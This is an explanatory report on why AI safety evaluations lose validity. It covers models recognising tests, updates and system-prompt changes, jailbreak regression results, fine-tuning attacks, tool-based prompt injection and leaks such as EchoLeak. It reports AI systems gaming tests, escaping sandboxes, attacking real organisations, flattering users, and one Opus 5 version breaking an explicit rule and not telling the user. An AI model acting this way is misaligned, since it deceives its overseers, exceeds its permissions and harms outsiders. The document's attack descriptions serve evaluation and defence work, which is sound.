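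The possible size of the error is easy to calculate. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of tests and always behaves well in those, while in the rest it behaves as it would in use. Then:

rate of misbehaviour in use = rate in the test / (1 − *r*)

Suppose a model always behaves well in tests it recognises, and behaves in the other tests as it would in use. If it misbehaves in 1% of all test runs, it will misbehave in 2% of runs in use if it recognises half the tests, and in 20% if it recognises 95% of them. If it recognises every test, the results are no evidence of how it behaves in use.

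Models seem to be recognising tests more often. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes figures from Anthropic's audits, in which an investigator inspects the model's internal activity. Awareness of being tested influenced a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. By the formula, an *r* of 43% would make the rate of misbehaviour in use about 1.8 times the measured rate. But cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so nobody outside the company can make the correction. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones.

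One way to measure how awareness of testing affects a model's behaviour is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat, and added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one artificial task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a developer shouldn't assume that a new version reacts to tests in the same way as the previous one.

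Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests with how they handled comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was measuring changed their results a great deal. The correct purpose and a false one moved the results in opposite directions. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly may therefore fail a test of something it does properly in real use. Comparing tests with real use measures the gap most directly, but it requires data from real use and covers only the kinds of decision that appear there.

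A model that believes it is in a simulation may also take risks because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's exercises, but in 89% of them it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fake. It might have behaved better if it had believed they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence, because a model can make the same mistake outside a simulation. In the July incident, Mythos 5 dismissed real people as simulated and attacked them.

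Tests that start from real conversations give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. But OpenAI notes that outside evaluators generally can't use such conversations because they are private. These evaluators have to build realistic scenarios themselves, which is becoming harder. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its replays of the July incident because the model recognised the simulation too often for the results to be reliable.

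## How model updates change safety behaviour

After releasing AI systems, developers continue to retrain models, rewrite instructions, adjust safeguards and fix software, often for reasons unrelated to safety. Any of these changes can alter behaviour tested earlier, and customers can't always tell that anything has changed.

### What providers change and what customers can see

A company that builds a product on a model can usually request a fixed version by name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that the weights behind each such name, the numbers the model learned in training, never change. Providers switch other names to newer versions over time. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company introduced chat-latest, a name that follows the model in ChatGPT, on May 5, 2026. By November 24, it had moved the name to a new version five times, about once every six weeks. Google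 also has names that switch automatically to the newest stable Gemini model, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions*.

Parts of an AI system can change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic warns that it can change the request router, the safety classifiers and the software that picks each word, and that these changes may occasionally alter behaviour slightly. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how two of its models processed images, three days after releasing them. It advised customers who use images to run their evaluations again.

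System prompts are only partly public. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company periodically updates the prompts in its apps, but these updates don't affect customers who use the programming interface. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, so outsiders who test the published prompt may be testing a different system from the one people use.

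Companies sometimes announce changes to classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company loosened its biology classifier in August. Staff rewrote the rules on what to block, used them to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. They checked that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful requests, which is less precise than a measured miss rate. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the update reached the company's own products before other cloud services, such as Amazon's, so for a time the same request to the same model could be handled differently depending on the service.

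When a classifier blocks Fable in Anthropic's apps, an older model answers instead, and Anthropic labels the answer. API customers get only a notice that Fable stopped, unless they have set up a fallback. One safeguard was hidden at first. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* that Fable 5 gave less effective help with developing advanced language models without telling users. Anthropic explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust takes longer. After an outcry, it apologised and made the safeguard visible.

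OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement, in which some requests that look like hacking go to GPT-5.2. At the time, only a test version of OpenAI's coding program told users about the switch. A tester who didn't notice the switch could record one model's answers under another model's name.

An AI product's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found substantial differences, including that GPT-4 had become less willing to answer sensitive questions.

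### How training for one goal can change other behaviour

All of a model's behaviours depend on the same weights, so training that improves one can alter another. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores a model's answers on several measures, such as correctness, safety and user approval, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The importance given to each measure determines which answers score highest.

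Suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If quality counts for 80% of the total and approval for 20%, the frank answer wins by 0.82 to 0.74. The developer then adds another measure, also worth 20%, on which the frank answer again scores 0.5 and the flattering answer 0.9. Quality now counts for only 60%, and the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.74. If the developer had tested each addition separately, the frank answer would have won both times.

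Training a model to refuse fewer harmless requests can also make it answer harmful ones more often. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than older ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), however, found that refusals were more stable within a family of models than between families. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of needless refusals rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%, and the rate of harmful answers stayed below 0.12%. Even when a model's refusal rate on a fixed set of prompts stays the same, an update can make the model easier or harder to jailbreak.

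### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model much more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change rewarded the model for answers similar to ones users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

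OpenAI had put the update through its usual checks. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good. Its safety tests focused on malicious users and sensitive subjects such as suicide. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could confirm this, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions and launch.

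The trial with users was poorly suited to catching this problem because it measured approval, partly through the same thumbs-up buttons that OpenAI had just used in training. A model that had learned to produce answers that users liked was likely to do well.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had clearly shown that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour or personality problems block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression.

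Repeating every earlier safety test might not have revealed the sycophancy, because none of the tests required for release measured it. The earlier results on malicious users may all still have held.

### The Grok instruction change

A few lines of instructions can change behaviour just as sharply. On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began posting antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation at length.

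At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated some of the software that feeds Grok and accidentally brought back old instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply, and a third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever views a user had already expressed. In a thread with hate speech, it followed the tone of the earlier posts. xAI identified the lines by removing parts of the instructions and seeing how the responses changed.

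Staff noticed the problem on the morning of July 8, but the update stayed live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company then removed the old code, reorganised the system and promised to publish the new system prompt. In a statement reproduced in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI stressed that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

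If xAI's account is right, a test of the model without those instructions could have given the same results before and after the update. A company that repeats its safety tests only when it changes the weights would not have rerun them that night.

### Three Claude models under the same attacks

Companies usually investigate an update after something has visibly gone wrong. Running the same test on successive versions can reveal less obvious changes. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, uses this approach to compare Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, a minor new version of Fable 5.

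Franco started with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, cybersecurity and misinformation. A separate AI model attacked all three targets using two methods. In the persuasion attack, it rewrote each request once, for example by appealing to authority or presenting the request as a hypothetical. In tree search, it tried several versions of each request and used the target's responses to refine the most promising versions for up to three rounds.

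An automatic scorer flagged apparent successes. Five AI models from five companies then judged each flagged answer, and Franco counted it as a success only if at least four rated it harmful. Successes that the scorer missed were not counted, so the rates are probably too low.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful tree searches | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Successful persuasion attacks | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
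| Both methods together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got any response | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, counting only attempts that got a response | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts that got a response | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5 was the hardest model to break, but attacks on its successor succeeded three times as often. Most of the increase came from persuasion, which succeeded 33 times against Fable 5 and 597 times against its successor. On criminal and economic requests, its success rate rose from 0.5% to 15.7%.

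Fable 5.1 was safer in other respects. On child safety requests, the success rate of tree search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Fable 5 also had the worst result of the three models on misinformation, despite its low overall rate. A company that chose a model by its overall score could easily pick the wrong one for its product.

Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 came partly from declining to respond more often. Among attempts that got a response, tree search worked almost as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that Fable 5 resisted persuasion better but was not much harder to break by tree search once it responded. This comparison is imperfect because each model responded to a different set of requests. The success rates across all attempts still matter because declining to respond also protects the public.

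Classifiers, rather than the models, may have caused some of the missing responses. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models, and Anthropic loosened its biology classifier in August. The figures may therefore reflect changes in safeguards as well as in weights.

The results also depend somewhat on how many judges must agree. Fable 5 was the most robust model however many votes Franco required. The least robust was Fable 5.1 if at least three judges had to agree, but Opus 4.8 if one or two votes were enough.

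### The change of attacker

The main weakness of the comparison is that Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other Fable model. Both attackers were open models from the Qwen family, altered so they would not refuse to write attacks. If the newer one was better at writing them, Fable 5.1 would look weaker than it was. Gray Swan's stronger attacker succeeded about six times as often as its weaker one against the same model, so the change of attacker could in principle account for the whole difference between the two Fable models.

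Franco offers three reasons to doubt that a better attacker explains the results. A better attacker should have improved both methods by similar amounts, but persuasion improved far more than tree search. It also shouldn't make a model look safer, yet Fable 5.1 looked safer on child safety. Finally, the attackers were similar in size and origin.

The first reason is weaker than it seems. A better writer might help persuasion much more than tree search, because persuasion depends on a single rewrite, while tree search gives even a mediocre attacker several chances to improve a request. Franco also puts the gap in tree search at "exactly zero" among attempts that got a response, although the measured rates were 9.74% and 12.07%. The improvement on child safety shows that the new attacker didn't hide every gain, but it might have made some gains look smaller than they were.

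Franco also changed the scorer for tree search. The judges confirmed 60% of the successes that the first scorer flagged against Fable 5, compared with 94% of those that the second flagged against Fable 5.1. Since the scorer also helped decide when to stop searching, false alarms may have ended some attacks on Fable 5 that would have worked later. Before the judges' review, the flagged rates were about 8.4% for Fable 5 and 9.3% for Fable 5.1, so the change of scorer could explain most of the difference in tree search results.

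The evidence from persuasion is stronger. Franco used the same scorer in both rounds, and it flagged about 0.8% of attempts against Fable 5 and 10.6% against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 probably did become easier to persuade, though Franco considers only the direction of the change defensible, not its size. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer model would settle the question, but Franco has not yet done so.

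Even with this uncertainty, the study is a good reason to test each point release separately, because a customer could not have known from the version number 5.1 that persuasion might work better than before.

### How many prompts a regression test needs

A regression test repeats an earlier test after an update to check whether anything has become worse. Franco made 15,652 attempts against each model, enough to rule out chance as the cause of the overall difference. With a much smaller test, a developer can easily miss a real change.

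Suppose a model fails on 2.7% of prompts before an update and 5% afterwards. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the change, which statisticians call 80% power. The developer also accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the true rates are equal, called 5% significance. The approximate number of prompts needed for each version is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

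Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance and 0.84 to 80% power. The formula gives about 1,100 prompts per version, which would produce around 30 failures before the update and 55 afterwards. With 200 prompts per version, the developer would have about a 22% chance of detecting the change, even though the failure rate had nearly doubled.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Prompts needed per version |
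|---|---|
| 2.72% and 8.19% | 270 |
| 2.7% and 5% | 1,100 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,700 |
| 4% and 5% | 6,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

Rare failures require large tests because most prompts don't trigger them. Like the bound for clean trials, the formula assumes that the prompts are independent.

A developer may need fewer prompts if it sends the same ones to both versions and compares the results prompt by prompt. If every prompt that defeats the better version also defeats the worse one, about 340 prompts are enough to tell 2.7% from 5%. If the two versions fail on entirely different prompts, the developer still needs about 1,100. Franco found that the three Claude models had largely different weak points, so a developer can't count on needing many fewer.

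The number of prompts needed grows quickly when a developer tests for each kind of harm separately. Ten independent comparisons at 5% significance have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. To keep the overall chance near 5%, the developer could require 0.5% significance for each comparison. This takes about 1,900 prompts per category for each version, or roughly 19,000 across all ten categories.

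Failing to find a difference also doesn't prove that there is none. Suppose the true failure rate has stayed at 2.7%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it hasn't risen by more than one percentage point. The developer would need to test each version on about 3,200 prompts.

### When customers retrain the model

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a copy of the model on them. The copy has new weights, so the provider's earlier safety findings may not apply to it.

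*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) investigates how little training it takes to weaken safeguards. In test-time training, a system trains briefly on material related to a request, answers with the adjusted weights and then discards the changes. Developers use it to improve performance on difficult tasks, but an attacker who influences the training material can misuse it.

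In a test of seven open models on 50 harmful requests, a request counted as successful if at least one of ten answers was harmful. After brief training on a few harmful examples, an average of 95% of requests succeeded. The success rate for the largest model, Llama 3 70B, rose from 4% to 94%. The attack also worked through a commercial fine-tuning service, where it fully jailbroke a model with 120 billion parameters for less than $2.

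Training without harmful examples had a smaller effect. When the models trained only on the text of the request they were about to answer, the average success rate rose from 4% to 17%. The increase was mostly in smaller models, and the two largest barely changed. These requests were harmful, so the result is little evidence of what happens when an honest customer trains a model on, say, invoices. Still, such a customer can't assume the original safeguards survived, since Antonelli and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary fine-tuning rapidly removed safety training.

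Brief retraining on a single prompt can make a model produce nonsense, which automatic judges sometimes mistake for a harmful answer. This mistake inflated measured success rates by up to 13 percentage points until researchers added a check for meaningless answers.

The researchers also propose a way for providers to catch such attacks. The provider keeps a private set of harmful texts and measures how likely the model is to produce them before and after the customer's training. A sharp rise suggests the training has weakened the safeguards. The method detected the basic attacks with few false alarms, but the researchers doubt it would work against attackers who adapt to it.

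### Models that learn during use

Almost every safety test assumes that the developer stops training a model before testing and releasing it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) examines what would happen if models instead kept learning from their users. Each conversation could change the weights, so the model in use would soon differ from the one evaluators tested.

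The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from whatever satisfies its users. When it refuses a request, some users object, most of them truthfully, that they are security professionals or are just trying to get their work done. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant learns that giving in after an objection usually pleases people, so it refuses less often. The original test of its refusals no longer describes its behaviour, even though nobody has attacked it.

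A model that kept learning every day after release would have no fixed version to certify. A regulator could approve one day's weights, but users would have different weights the next day. There would also be no obvious point at which to call the model a new version and test it again. If each day's learning had a 99.9% chance of leaving a particular finding intact, independently of the other days, the finding would have only a 69% chance of still holding after a year.

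Frequent testing would help only partly, because a model that also learned from the tests might get better at passing them without becoming safer. The essay therefore suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state, recording what it learns, and separating the parts that support safe behaviour from the parts that keep learning. Researchers might also directly monitor the internal mechanisms behind refusals. None of these methods is ready, but as of January 2026, leading models did not yet learn continually from their users at scale, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

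Test-time training changes a model's weights for a single request and then restores them. Evaluators can test the fixed starting weights, but their findings may not hold for the temporary weights that produce the answer. To cover those, evaluators would have to test the model together with its training procedure, including the material that users can feed into it.

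## How new tools and permissions change the system that was tested

A company can change an AI system a great deal without retraining the model, by connecting it to new tools or giving it new permissions, such as the right to read a mailbox or spend money. Each new tool or permission creates a configuration that nobody has tested, even if every earlier finding about the model still holds.

### From a chat window to a bank account

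Suppose a company tests a chat assistant and finds that it refuses 99% of harmful requests. The assistant can only write text, and only employees write to it. When it makes a mistake, somebody reads a bad answer and can ignore it.

The company then lets the assistant read employees' email, so anyone who knows an employee's address can send text to the model. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. If a stranger's email includes a request for the latest contracts, the model may treat it as an instruction from the employee. This is called prompt injection. The stranger gains little at this stage, because the answer appears only on the employee's screen.

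A month later, the company lets the assistant send email too. The model is no easier to fool than before, but if it makes the same mistake, it can now email the contracts to the stranger.

| New ability | Who can now put text in front of the model | What a mistake can now cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reading email | Anyone who knows an employee's address | A misleading answer |
| Sending email | Nobody new | A leak of private information |
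| Browsing the web | Anyone who can write on a page it visits | Unwanted actions on websites where the user has logged in |
| Running code | Authors of the files and software it uses | Deleted files or stolen passwords |
| Paying bills | Anyone who can submit an invoice | Lost money |

The original finding about refusals does not cover this, because the employee's request is harmless and the harmful instruction comes from someone else. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) notes that the same text can be harmless in a sealed-off chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can change a database.

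The risk also depends on how much outside text the system reads. If the assistant reads 100,000 outside emails a day, one in 10,000 contains an injection, and the model follows 1% of those injections, an attack succeeds about once every ten days. If the company then adds a browser and the assistant also reads 400,000 web pages a day, an attack succeeds about once every two days at the same rates.

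### Why tests of single tools do not add up

Two tools can each pass a safety test and still be dangerous together. For example, a system can leak private files only if it has both a tool that searches them and a way to send information out, such as a messaging tool. Anthropic warns in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that prompt injection is especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act on the user's behalf.

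Ten tools form 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. To support the claim that a pair fails at most 1% of the time, a developer needs 299 independent trials of that pair without a failure. Testing all 45 pairs therefore takes 13,455 trials, and adding the eleventh tool requires another 2,990. Some failures occur only when three tools are used together. Ten tools form 120 groups of three, and the eleventh adds 45.

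Testers can reduce the work by sorting tools according to what they do. Suppose three of the ten tools bring in outside text, four read private data, two send information out and one is a calculator. Testers can start with the 24 combinations that include one tool from each of the first three groups (3 × 4 × 2). A third tool that sends information out would add 12 combinations. But a single tool can belong to several groups, as an email account does when it receives strangers' text, holds private messages and can send them to anyone.

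EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, came from a combination of ordinary features. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could leak internal information to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. Separate tests of how Copilot reads incoming mail, searches internal files and displays outside content could have missed the leak.

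A defence for one part of a system may not protect another. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that rules about which documents a search may return don't protect secrets in the system prompt.

### How an approved tool can change

Even if a company never adds a tool, the ones it has approved may change. Many outside tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) traced MCP's spread through 33,319 code repositories on GitHub.

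Under this standard, a program called a server offers one or more tools. The AI application gets a list of these tools from the server, with a written description of each, and passes it to the model. The model uses the descriptions to decide which tool to call. Whoever runs the server therefore controls what the tool does and some of the text the model reads, and can change either after a customer has approved the tool.

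*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the standard's public registry, where anyone can list a server. In August 2026 it held 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. Between versions, 51.1% of those 8,900 servers had changed their description, software packages or network addresses. For 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the listed names stayed the same while the description or destination changed.

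The most worrying change was that 370 servers kept their names but moved to a different host, which sent users' data to a different place. Under the standard, users who have already installed such a server get no notice of the move. Kraishan assumes most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed the same registry for 89 days and found slower change. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries had changed in some way and 3.3% had a new description. The two studies are compatible because Kraishan's percentages leave out servers with only one version and cover up to a year of changes.

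If a product uses ten outside servers, each with an independent 11.9% chance of a changed entry within a month, the chance that at least one entry will change in that time is 72%, and the chance that at least one description will change is 29%. But these averages fit few individual servers. In Bharti's data, three-quarters of the servers observed often enough never changed, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. A customer who picks ten stable servers may see no changes for months.

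Neither study measured what the tools did. The registry doesn't record versions of the tools themselves, so a server could start behaving differently without a change to its entry. A changed entry, though, is rarely a sign of an attack. Kraishan searched the code of 14,353 servers for tool descriptions with hidden instructions and found none, although the search would have missed well-disguised ones.

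Kraishan recommends that when a user approves a server, the AI application record the server's host and a digital fingerprint of its software, then warn the user if either changes. This works best for servers that run on the user's computer. The operator of a remote server can replace its code without changing the host.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

The results in Anthropic's Opus 5 card vary greatly with the model, the tools and the safeguards. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, first without extra safeguards and then with them. All the models used extended thinking. In computer use, an agent views screenshots and controls a mouse and keyboard.

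| Setting | Attempts | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 7.03% → 2.09% | 0.45% → 0.41% | 0.56% → 0.18% |
| Computer use | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 7.14% → 5.11% | 0.82% → 0.46% | 0.54% → 0.25% |
| Browsing | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 31.5% → 0.08% | 29.7% → 0% | 3.70% → 0% |

Without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time in the browser, 66 times the rate in coding. Part of the gap may come from the difference in attackers, since an automated program attacked the coding agent and professional red-teamers wrote the browser attacks. Even so, a developer who had tested only coding would have had no warning of the higher rate when adding a browser.

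The safeguards also differed. Anthropic used only probes in coding and computer use, but in the browser it used auto mode, which combines probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The zeros in the table were therefore measured with auto mode on.

The 0.54% success rate for Opus 5 in computer use is an average across 14 scenarios. It represents about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one scenario, where the rate was about 7.5%. A customer whose product resembles that scenario faces a much higher risk than the 0.54% average.

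The zero for browsing also doesn't rule out failures. Ten attempts at one scenario are not independent, so it is safer to count 129 trials than 1,290. Even with no failures in 129 independent trials, at least one of ten attempts could still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios.

The result for browsing doesn't carry over to other products that use auto mode. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that worked about 80% of the time. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that auto mode sometimes prevented the agent from stopping the harmful code. Anthropic had recently made auto mode the default in Claude Code.

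Improved safeguards protected Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, much better than earlier ones did. An adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each browser environment succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the earlier safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. Anthropic cautioned that even a 1% success rate represents "meaningful risk".

### What repeated attempts and other testers add

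Attackers can usually try more than once. In a test by Gray Swan, a single strong attack got through Opus 4.5's defences 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The observed 63% suggests that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others, so a developer can't use the single-attempt rate alone to work out the risk from persistent attackers.

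VentureBeat reports that no attacks on the next model, Opus 4.6, succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts only to 57.1%.

The largest independent evidence comes from a public competition that Gray Swan ran with sponsorship from AISI and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To count as a success, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and leave no trace in the agent's final answer to the user. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5%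 for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept coming at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that the contestants were running out of ideas.

These attackers knew more than most real ones would, because they could see the conversation and knew which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. But the competition did not test attacks that continue over several turns, which might succeed more often.

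The published single-attempt attack success rates for Opus 4.5 are 0.5% and 4.7%, and there is also a figure of 8.0% for browsing without safeguards. These figures don't contradict each other, because they come from different attackers, tools and definitions of success. Quoting any of them without the test conditions would be misleading.

The Opus 5 card reports results for OpenAI's models on 1,130 attacks from a follow-up to the competition. Within 15 attempts, attackers had a 20.8% chance of success against GPT-5.5, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% against Opus 5. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and because it used a fixed list of attacks, the results show little about attackers who adapt to each model. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

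### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They had spent five months getting into employees' computers, as Constantin (2026) describes in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. On October 20, they used an engineer's hijacked computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to reach the service that authorises transfers and drained the first five wallets within four minutes.

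The attackers may not have needed to trick the AI tool. Requests from a hijacked computer look like requests from the employee who owns it, so a tool can do what its designers intended and still help a thief. A test of how the tool responds to employees would not reveal this, because it assumes the requests come from employees.

The tool's contribution is unclear, since attackers who already controlled an engineer's computer might have found another way in. The security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's own AI tool was the only new element, and he also blames reused credentials and an overly broad permission for deploying software. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials connected with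 the affected engineers.

### Test models that reached real systems

AI companies have also been wrong about what their own models could reach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

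An outside partner had built the exercises. Anthropic stated in its instructions that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic had also left out the cyber safeguards it uses on its released models, as is standard in such exercises, because it wanted to measure the models' own capabilities. Omitting those safeguards is safe only in a properly isolated environment, so the false assumption that the models were offline left outsiders protected by neither isolation nor safeguards.

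In the most damaging case Anthropic reported in July, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems downloaded and ran. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. A third model broke into another company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real.

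Anthropic found these three incidents in July, in a review of about 141,000 test runs. The two affected organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything. The review missed the January incident, which Anthropic found only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

At first, Anthropic mainly blamed the faulty setup. In September, it concluded that the models had also dismissed evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

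Two other incidents in 2026 involved different mistakes about access. OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in the AISI exercise in which it attacked an outsider's software project.

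### Limits that hold when the model errs

Since no model resists every injection, a developer can limit the damage with ordinary software that the model can't override. Suppose a payment service sends no more than $500 a day in total, and only to approved suppliers. The company can lose at most $182,500 in a year, even if attackers control the model every day. That finding still holds after new jailbreaks and model updates, as long as the limit works and nobody changes it.

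An instruction to the model offers no such guarantee. During Anthropic's internal use of Opus 5, an early version tried to get around a sandbox's network restrictions and failed only because the sandbox lacked the weakness it was trying to exploit. A nearly final version had clear instructions not to fetch web pages with a certain program. It considered the rule, reasoned that it could fetch the page anyway, did so, and didn't tell the user.

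Outside limits work only if someone has set them up correctly. In Anthropic's hacking exercises, the supposed limit on internet access didn't exist. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal this. A tester can do this check without an AI model by trying to reach an outside address from the test machine.

A correctly configured limit can still contain a software flaw, as the escape at OpenAI shows, and more capable models are better at finding such flaws. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that tighter sandboxes help but are hard to secure against something much smarter than their builders.

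Some harmful actions also fall within the limits. In one scenario from the public competition, an agent was helping a user find urgent emails. The attacker wanted it to mark a message about a critical contract deadline as read and leave that message out of the summary. A user who wants help with email may well allow an agent to mark messages as read, so a permission check would allow this action. Requiring the user's approval for every action would help only if the user noticed which message was involved.

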